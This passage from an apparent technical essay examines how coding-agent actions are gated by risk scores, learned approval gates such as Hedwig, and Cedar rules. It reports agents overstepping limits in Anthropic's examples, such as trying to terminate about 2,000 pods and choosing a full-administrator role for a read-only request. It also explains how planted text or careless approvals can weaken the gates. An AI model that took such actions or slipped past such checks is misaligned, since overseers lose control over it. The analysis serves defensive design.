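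The formula leaves out the loss from harmless changes that a reviewer wrongly rejects. It also treats *h* as fixed, although reviewers are less likely to catch a problem when they have to review more often. If a team lowers its threshold, its reviewers may therefore miss too many problems to justify the lower threshold.

In the 2023 test data, the average chance of an incident was about 0.3% in the riskier half of the changes and 0.04% in the safer half. As a rough estimate using the invented costs above, it would be worth asking the strong reviewer about both halves and the weak one only about the riskier half. The costs of a review and of an incident are surely both higher at Meta, since reviewing code takes longer than answering a prompt and an outage can affect millions of people.

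Teams can also set more than one threshold. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a fine-tuned Llama model whose risk score can trigger different responses, such as a warning, an extra review or a block.

### Calibration and drift

The formula requires *p* to be a calibrated probability, meaning that changes scored at 5% cause harm about 5% of the time. A threshold set by workload needs only a good ranking of changes, which a model can produce without being calibrated.

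Meta's 2024 training method shows that a model can rank changes correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Because harmful changes were so rare, Abreu and colleagues rebalanced the training data to include one harmful change for every five harmless ones. The test data had one for about every 590. A model that had learned the artificial mixture would give probabilities that were far too high. Multiplying the odds by 5/590 corrects this, so a raw score of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes a probability of about 0.8%. The correction keeps the changes in the same order, so the rebalancing did no harm to Meta's gating by percentage.

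A team can check calibration by grouping past changes by score and counting how many in each group caused harm. This is slow because harmful changes are rare. To confirm a true rate of 5% to within one percentage point, the team needs roughly 1,800 changes with scores near 5%, which a small company may not have.

Calibration can also degrade. *KG-Commit* (2026), a study of defect prediction, explains that labels arrive late, because nobody knows at first whether a new change is harmful, and that the share of harmful changes shifts over time. A gate can make the problem worse, because when it permanently blocks a change, nobody learns whether that change would have caused an incident.

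Coding agents make drift more likely. Adams and colleagues report that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year and lines of code per change more than doubled. They attribute over 80% of the growth to agents. Even if the risk per change stayed the same, 51% more changes would mean 51% more incidents getting past a gate that stops a fixed share of them.

A score trained on human-written code may also be inaccurate for an agent's code. The logistic regression used the number of changes the author had released before. For a person, this number reflects experience, but an automated account can release many changes without gaining any knowledge of the service it is changing. In the model Mockus and colleagues describe, a longer test plan lowered the risk score, presumably because careful engineers write longer plans. An agent can produce a long plan in seconds whether or not the tests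 are good.

The code itself may differ too. GitHub's guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites a January 2026 study that found more redundancy and technical debt in agent-written changes than in human-written ones, even though the agent-written changes looked clean. A model that learned to associate untidy code with incidents could underestimate the risk of such changes. These are reasons to expect errors, but Meta's papers do not report the score's accuracy separately for human-written and agent-written changes. A company that adopts such a score should measure its accuracy on each group before relying on one threshold for both.

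### Automatic approval of low-risk changes

The same score can identify changes that need no human review. Meta's system for this, called RADAR, had reviewed more than 535,000 changes by the time Adams and colleagues described it, and had released more than 331,000 of them. A change from an AI agent has to pass three checks:

1. *Written rules.* The change must come from an approved source and must not touch certain code, such as code subject to financial controls.
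2. *The risk score.* The score must be below the threshold for that source.
3. *A model's review.* A language model reads the change and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. Any sign of risk, such as a suspected bug, sends the change to a person.

Changes that pass are released after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

By default, a human author's change qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%, while an automated change qualifies if it is among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from a trusted task. Each trusted task is narrow, such as removing unused code, and over the previous 60 days it must have caused no production incidents, had few reversals or rejections, and released a minimum number of changes. This record compensates for some of the score's uncertainty about agent-written code, because it shows how that kind of change has turned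 out.

A clean record is still limited evidence for rare harms. After 1,000 changes without an incident, a task's true incident rate could be as high as about 0.3%, above the 0.17% average in the 2023 test data. The record also becomes weaker evidence when the agent changes. Stark reports that the software vendor Ona treats swapping the AI model as a material change to the approval policy, which needs a senior manager's consent.

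Adams and colleagues report that engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and that RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. RADAR selects easy changes, so neither figure shows that automatic review is safer than human review. In the 2023 test data, the safer half of the changes caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half. A gate that approved everything in the safer half would therefore look about eight times safer than human reviewers who handled the riskier half.

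Meta also raised one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and 60% of eligible changes are now approved. Adams and colleagues say that safety did not suffer, but they give no approval rate from before Meta raised the threshold and only one overall incident rate, so readers cannot compare the two periods. The claim that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" cannot be literally true, because a duration cannot fall by more than 100%.

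Experts examined the production incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". If this means that ordinary review would have missed them all, *h* was close to zero for those incidents, and an extra approval would have achieved little.

Other companies have gone in the same direction. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases and that over 19% go through without a human reviewer. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a cautious rollout in which the company first scored changes silently, then showed engineers the scores and let them report mistakes, and only then let the agent approve low-risk changes. Vercel checked the scores' accuracy against its own staff's risk assessments, which is quicker than waiting for incidents but repeats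 any blind spots the staff have.

Some agent-written changes skip review without any such preparation. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents changed both a program and the systems that deploy it, and found that 43% to 56% merged without human inspection. A mistake in such a change can spread well beyond the program.

### Hedwig, a gate that learns from approvals

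Meta's score is trained on past incidents. Most users of coding agents have no record of incidents, but they do have a long record of approvals and refusals. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent whose gate learns from that record.

Hedwig scores each proposed action with a logistic regression that uses 13 features, including the size of the change, its blast radius and the user's earlier decisions on similar actions. In the demonstration, an action scoring above 0.90 runs silently. One between 0.20 and 0.90 runs but appears in a summary for later inspection, and one below 0.20 needs the user's approval. Each user decision adjusts the formula, so five approvals for one file, for example, make later prompts about that file less likely. If the user has approved at least 90% of requests, Hedwig also checks in less often and skips its review of low-risk plans.

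Some protections stay in place whatever the user has approved. Software enforces hard constraints, such as a ban on writing to production settings, before the learned score applies. Plans that touch security-sensitive or low-trust files still need a check, and so do files the agent has not read before. Users can also withdraw trust from one topic without erasing the rest of the history.

Shukla and colleagues evaluated Hedwig in a simulation. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, wrote 20 decisions for each, and replayed them three times to train the gate. The agent then completed two small programming tasks involving 11 write operations. It checked in 6 times after the cautious history and 4 times after the permissive one. Another model, used as a judge, labeled 4 of the operations as ones the cautious developer would have wanted to review, and Hedwig checked in on all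 4. The simulation shows that the gate responds to its history, but it doesn't establish that the gate responds well, because each condition ran only once and no real users were involved.

One of the formula's weights moved in the wrong direction. The weight on risky types of change shifted towards automatic approval after training on the cautious developer, who had refused such changes, and towards asking after training on the permissive developer. Other features may have absorbed the effect of the refusals, but a user who inspected the weights could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

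Careless approvals are the larger danger. Someone who approves everything without reading passes Hedwig's 90% mark, and so would a typical Claude Code user, with an approval rate of 97%. The gate then counts each careless approval as evidence that similar actions are acceptable and prompts the user less often, which leaves fewer chances to refuse an action and correct the gate.

Shukla and colleagues did not test a careless developer. Hedwig does record how carefully a user reviews changes, which might slow the drop in prompts when a developer approves carelessly. A safer design would let approvals reduce prompts only for actions the user can undo, and would prompt more often again after a reversal or a failed test. Hedwig already uses failed tests as a signal, but it does not yet consider whether a change is reversible. A series of harmless approvals could therefore make it less likely to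 ask before a permanent deletion, unless a fixed constraint covers that action.

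## Combining rule-based and risk-based gates

Hedwig applies its fixed constraints before its learned score. A team that runs both kinds of gate also needs to set an order, because the two kinds require different maintenance and fail in different ways.

| | Rule-based gate | Risk-based gate |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A condition, and current facts to test it against | The action, the user's request, criteria, a threshold and enough context |
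| Who maintains it | The rule's owner and whoever keeps the facts current | The owner of the criteria and threshold, and often a vendor who changes the model |
| How to test it | Examples that should and should not match; sometimes a mathematical proof | Labelled dangerous and harmless actions, again after each change of model or criteria |
| What to log | The rule's version, the values it read and the decision | The score or verdict, the reason, the model's version and everything the model received |
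| How it fails | The same way every time, on cases the author did not foresee | Unpredictably, by misjudging an action's reach or the user's consent |
| If information is missing | Blocks or asks, provided the author specified this | Should block or ask, but the model may answer confidently anyway |

A team can check only a sample of a model's decisions, but it can check some rules against every possible request. Cedar, a language from AWS for writing access rules, makes this practical by leaving out loops and stored state. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes an analysis tool that turns rules into mathematical formulas to find rules that never apply or always apply. In one example, a faulty rule allows a refund only if the customer's membership tier is both Gold and Platinum, so it never allows any.

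The tool can also compare two versions of a rule. In another example, adding a condition to an exception loosens the rule, although the change looks stricter. The exception now covers fewer orders, so the rule allows more of them, including an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version refused.

The analysis can't show whether a consistent rule is the one its author meant to write. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a policy that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule printed below it requires an amount under $500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500. A single test with that amount would expose the mistake.

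### The order of the layers

An action should meet the layers in this order:

1. *Access limits.* The sandbox and the agent's credentials determine what it can reach. They come first because they work even if nobody recognises an action as dangerous.
2. *Denials that no score can override.* These cover actions the agent must never take, such as deleting backups. They come before any layer that can approve an action.
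3. *Narrow allow rules.* Routine commands such as `npm test` run at once. This saves the cost and delay of a model's review, and the model can't raise a false alarm on a command it never receives.
4. *A risk judgment on the remainder.* The model reviews only what the rules leave undecided.
5. *A person.* People handle the actions that a rule reserves for them and those the model can't settle. They come last because their attention is the scarcest resource.

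If a rule and a risk score lead to different decisions about an action, the stricter decision should apply. The decisions, from least to most strict, are "allow", "ask" and "deny", so a high score can change "allow" to "ask", but a low score can't change "deny". Adding a risk score to the rules can then only reduce the number of dangerous actions that get through.

Adding a risk model could make the system less safe if its score could loosen a prohibition. Teams prohibit actions when a single mistake would do too much harm. If the model could lift a prohibition and wrongly cleared 10% of dangerous requests, those requests would go ahead, when the rule alone would have blocked them.

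Cedar builds this principle into the language. It denies a request if any `forbid` rule matches, even if `permit` rules also match, and it denies requests that match no rule. An exception in a `forbid` rule removes only that prohibition, so a `permit` rule must still match before the action can run.

Narrow allow rules depart from this principle because they let an action skip the score. That is safe only if the score would almost never have changed the outcome. If *b* is the share of dangerous actions that match an allow rule, and *c* is the model's catch rate on the actions it reviews, the two layers catch (1 − *b*)*c* of all dangerous actions. For example, if 60% of dangerous commands begin with `python` and a rule allows that word, a model with a 90% catch rate stops only 36% of all dangerous commands. A test of the model alone would still show a 90% catch rate, so the team could easily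 overlook the loss.

OpenAI warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard" but leaves users to narrow them, whereas Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends tying each standing approval to a specific command, form of argument or resource, and advises against wildcard approvals. For higher-risk operations, reviewers should have to renew standing approvals at set intervals or be unable to grant them.

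The order of checks also matters inside a single gate. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a deterministic classifier for banks and other regulated companies. It assigns coding tasks to one of three levels of oversight based on their regulatory impact, closeness to customers, reversibility and data sensitivity. The classifier checks a list of conditions in order and stops at the first match.

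Kang claims that raising any of the four risks never lowers the level of oversight. But the published algorithm assigns the middle level to a task that directly affects customers without checking whether its data is uncertain, which would require the strictest level. An internal task with equally uncertain data does get that check and is assigned the strictest level, so the riskier task gets less oversight. Checking every condition and keeping the strictest result would avoid this. Codex handles overlapping command rules that way.

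### AWS's three tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by their impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but the operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions require a person's explicit approval.

AWS recommends writing the tiers as Cedar rules and enforcing them at a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The rules can depend on the type of action and on context, such as how often the agent has made a request, the time of day, and any recent anomalies.

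A model may suggest a tier, but AWS wants deterministic logic to set the final one. If the model is exposed to the same untrusted content as the request, text planted there could cause it to label a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS doesn't specify how the deterministic layer should re-check the model's suggestion. The layer could, for example, accept suggestions that raise the tier and ignore those that lower it.

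The source of each fact matters too. In one of the Cedar examples, a discount depends on the customer's tier and the size of the order. The tier comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, while the order size comes from the model's tool call. Similarly, a rule for a coding agent should get the name of the target environment from the deployment platform, because the agent may be wrong about it.

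The two AWS guides differ on minor changes. One lets low-risk, reversible actions run without review, while the other's baseline requires a reviewer to approve even low-risk writes. The first is more practical for a coding agent, because every file edit is a write and version control makes most edits easy to reverse. Requiring approval for each one would cause the approval fatigue that AWS warns about.

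AWS also presents Kiro, the agent in the December outage, as an example of this approach. In supervised mode, a person reviews each action before it takes effect, and in autopilot mode the agent has full autonomy. But a mode applies to the whole session, so it can't treat a harmless edit differently from the deletion of an environment, as tiers are meant to do.

Nobody has yet measured how much tiered oversight slows agents down. Kang calculates that three levels of oversight would preserve 84% to 97% of the agents' speed, but every input is an assumption, including the share of tasks at each level and how much review slows them down. Kang would also let tasks move to a lighter level after 20 clean deployments in a row, if they meet other conditions such as approval from compliance staff. A clean run proves little by itself, because a type of task that causes trouble 10% of the time has about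 a 12% chance of completing 20 deployments without any.

### Who may approve the remainder

Claude Code and Codex also apply rules before the model. Unlike AWS's arrangement, they let the model approve actions that no rule settles, without involving a person. These include some irreversible actions, if the model concludes that the user asked for them. AWS's tiers require a person to approve every irreversible action.

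AWS's arrangement is easier to audit, and planted text can't change the outcome of a fixed rule. Planted text is a greater risk for Codex than for Claude Code because Codex's reviewer receives tool output and Claude Code's classifier does not.

Fixed rules work best when the agent uses named tools with separate arguments, such as a refund tool with an amount. A coding agent does much of its work through a shell, where the whole action is one piece of text, so a rule can do little more than match that text. A gateway that enforces these rules also covers only the traffic that passes through it. If an agent runs a cloud command from a developer's laptop with the developer's credentials, the gateway's rules don't apply.

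The approve tier also relies on human reviewers, and those in Anthropic's experiment caught few of the planted commands. AWS's reviewers would receive fewer requests with more context, which should help, but AWS gives no catch rate.

Model approvers can cover actions that nobody thought to list. Anthropic describes three that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
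- In a long session, it tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.
- Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control.

A rule could forbid the administrator role, but enforcing a rule against any role broader than the request would require judgment about what the request means. Anthropic chose these examples and doesn't say how many similar actions the classifier allowed.

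The other argument for model approvers is that people avoid gates that interrupt them too often. Trębacz and colleagues argue for Auto-review on these grounds, because a user who switches to full access has no gate at all. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. But these users chose auto mode, and people who produce more code may be more likely to choose it.

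A team can use a model to approve shell commands whose effects stay within a project or are easy to undo, but a rule should require a person's approval for irreversible changes to shared systems. The agent should make those changes through a tool with separate arguments that the rule can check.

### One task, action by action

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a rounding bug in a company's invoicing service and release the fix. Many other services depend on this one, and the company has frozen releases until Monday. The fix requires a package the project already lists as a dependency and a change to the database table that stores invoices.

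| Action | Gate that decides | Data it reads | Outcome | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the rounding function | Sandbox | File path, writable folders | Runs | Path, sandbox settings |
| Install the declared package | Narrow allow rule | Approved lock file, company package registry | Runs | Rule, package version, file hash |
| Migrate the live database | Risk judgment, then a person | Migration file, dependent services, age of the backup, user's request | The database's owner approves part of it | Score, reason, model version, file hash, reviewer, times of request and answer |
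| Deploy the service | Denial during the freeze | Release calendar, service tier, target environment | Blocked | Rule, calendar entry, tier, target |

*The edit* stays inside the workspace, so it runs without a prompt. A person reviews it at the merge gate.

*The installation* matches a rule that compares the package with the lock file, which lists the exact versions a project uses. The rule should use the last version a person approved, because the agent could otherwise add a package to the copy in its workspace and then install it.

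Claude Code gets a similar result with a model. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, this classifier allows declared dependencies by default. If the command runs in the sandbox, the agent must name the addresses it needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. If the classifier approves, the agent can reach those addresses for that command only.

*The migration* copies the amounts into a new column and drops the old one. No rule decides it, so it goes to the risk model, which detects that the reporting service read the old column the night before and that the latest backup is 26 hours old. The score exceeds the threshold, so the database's owner receives a request with both facts. She approves adding the new column but rejects dropping the old one. The agent must submit a new file for review because her approval covers only the version she saw.

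AWS's test would send this migration to a person whatever its score, because dropping a column can destroy data. That would be a sensible rule to add. The model would still help find the services that depend on the column, which the rule's author can't list in advance. Claude Code's default rules would block the migration because the user asked for a release but never mentioned a database.

The freeze blocks the deployment before any model reviews it. Neither a low risk score nor a message from the user can lift the freeze. If the fix is urgent, the release manager has to enter an exception in the calendar, which leaves a record of who made the decision.

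The calendar matters because a freeze stated only in the conversation can be lost. If a user tells Claude Code to wait before deploying, the classifier blocks deployments even where the default rules would allow them. But it rereads the instruction from the transcript at each check, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

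The log should let someone reconstruct all four decisions. For human approvals, AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the action, the decision, the times of the request and the answer, and any escalation to another reviewer. The products' default records are less complete. Claude Code keeps a list of recent denials, but Anthropic notes that it leaves out actions blocked because the classifier gave no usable answer, so a team that relied on this list would miss those failures.

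Someone also has to read the log. When a security alert is raised at OpenAI, another AI system examines the user's request, the agent's actions and the approval decisions. The security team uses its analysis to decide whether the agent just made a mistake or the alert needs further investigation.

### When layers fail together

The usual argument for combining gates is that one catches what another misses. Suppose a rule misses 10% of dangerous actions and a model misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 2% of those actions. But errors are often related. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped fewer of the commands that auto mode had missed than they would have if the errors were unrelated.

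Shared data creates a stronger link. Suppose both gates look up services in the same catalogue, and for a share *s* of dangerous actions the entry is out of date in a way that makes both gates miss. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their miss rates when the data is current, and those errors are unrelated, the combined miss rate is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*₁*m*₂.

The table uses the miss rates above and assumes that *s* is 5%.

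| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Rule only | 14.5% |
| Model only | 24.0% |
| Rule and model | 6.9% |
| Rule, model and a third gate that misses 20% and uses the same catalogue | 5.4% |
| Rule and model, with half as many outdated entries | 4.5% |

Correcting half of the outdated entries helps more than adding a third gate. The miss rate can't fall below 5% while the outdated entries remain, no matter how many gates use the catalogue. Extra gates also add false alarms. If one gate wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, another wrongly stops 2%, and either can block an action on its own, together they stop about 3%.

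In the invoicing example, suppose the catalogue still lists the service as minor, although half the company came to depend on it last month. The freeze covers only critical services, so the denial doesn't apply. The model uses the same entry and gives the deployment a low score. Even if the action reaches a person, the request describes the service as minor, so one bad entry has caused all three layers to fail.

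Failing closed doesn't help here, because nothing appears to be missing. Kang acknowledges that the proposed classifier has the same weakness. It escalates a task when the task's data is uncertain, but it can misclassify the task when the data looks certain and is wrong.

Approval requests can also fail because the data about owners is incorrect. If the listed owner has left the company, the request goes unanswered. AWS recommends sending it to a second reviewer after a time limit and usually blocking the action if nobody responds. If the listed owner has only changed teams, they may approve a change to a system they no longer understand.

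Environment data can go out of date in a similar way. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive. An administrator can list the sensitive servers instead, but according to Anthropic, the list replaces the name-based guess. If nobody adds a new production server to the list, it lacks the protection that having "prod" in its name would have given it by default.

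Peles concludes that both kinds of gate should read from one connected data source, a product his employer sells. A single source is easier to keep current than separate copies in every workflow. However, one wrong entry can cause errors in every gate at once, so at least one layer should not depend on it. Access limits are the best candidate because they apply regardless of a service's catalogue entry.

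Gates can also check how old their data is. If entries are dated and the gate treats old ones as missing, it will refer the decision to a person instead of relying on an outdated record. Where possible, a gate should query the live system, for example by getting the target environment from the deployment platform. Kang proposes a quarterly review of the register of regulated functions. That may be often enough for regulations, but services and their owners can change every week.

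### Moving human review to what rules cannot encode

Combining the two kinds of gates saves people time only if rules take over routine review. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners from a survey of 50 about this. One software architect said reviewing an AI-written implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it. Four of the five described automated checks as increasingly important, and none supported leaving the work entirely to agents.

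A senior engineer at a digital agency argues that "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting". Linting automatically checks source code for forbidden patterns. Under this approach, when reviewers keep making the same comment, the team turns it into a check that stops the build. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether the design makes sense, whether anyone can maintain it, and whether the team could diagnose a failure.

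How closely people need to read the code depends on what is at stake. The architect said that a short-lived prototype may not need anyone to understand each line, but a database migration requires precise understanding of every statement. Another interviewee said that insufficiently reviewed AI-generated changes accumulated over several months until his team had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it.

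Stolze and Strässle also found teams using instruction files and automatic checks together. The check still works if the agent ignores the file or the file is out of date. But the check can become outdated too. If a team changes a convention without updating the file or the check, the agent will follow the old convention and the check will pass.

The study is small and relies on self-reports. The participants came from one Swiss university's alumni network, and the engineer who made the remark about linting is one of the study's two authors. Stolze, the other author, settled the analysis before the engineer became a co-author and checked the quotations against the transcripts without him, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

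*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Over 12 weeks, one engineer used coding agents to build a system that makes documents accessible to people with disabilities. He read almost none of the 420,000 lines of production code. When a kind of failure recurred, he either changed the design so that it could no longer happen or added a check to detect it.

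He first relied on model judgment to protect the system's structure, using agents to audit other agents' work against written descriptions. As the code grew, a full audit no longer fit into an agent's context. The audits were expensive, their results varied, and the structure deteriorated. He then wrote a catalogue that precisely defined each component and its boundaries. One part of the system at a time, he replaced the agents' audits with fixed checks that looked up the facts in the catalogue.

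Davis and colleagues argue that instructions alone stop working at this speed, because even a rare violation becomes a certainty over 18,662 commits. The engineer kept his instructions but added checks that the agents could not ignore. He also had the relevant rules inserted into each agent's task before it started editing, so it wasted less time on changes the checks would reject.

Tests, checks, documentation and tools came to 1.16 million lines, almost three times the size of the product, and included 577 checks written for this project. These checks can become outdated, so a team that copies the approach would also have to review them and remove old ones.

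The study covers one project, so it can't show how often this works. The engineer was an unusually experienced software engineering professor who co-wrote the study and could change any part of the system himself. Davis and colleagues expect worse results where engineers lack that authority, because those engineers can fix each failure as it appears but can't add the rule that would prevent the next one.
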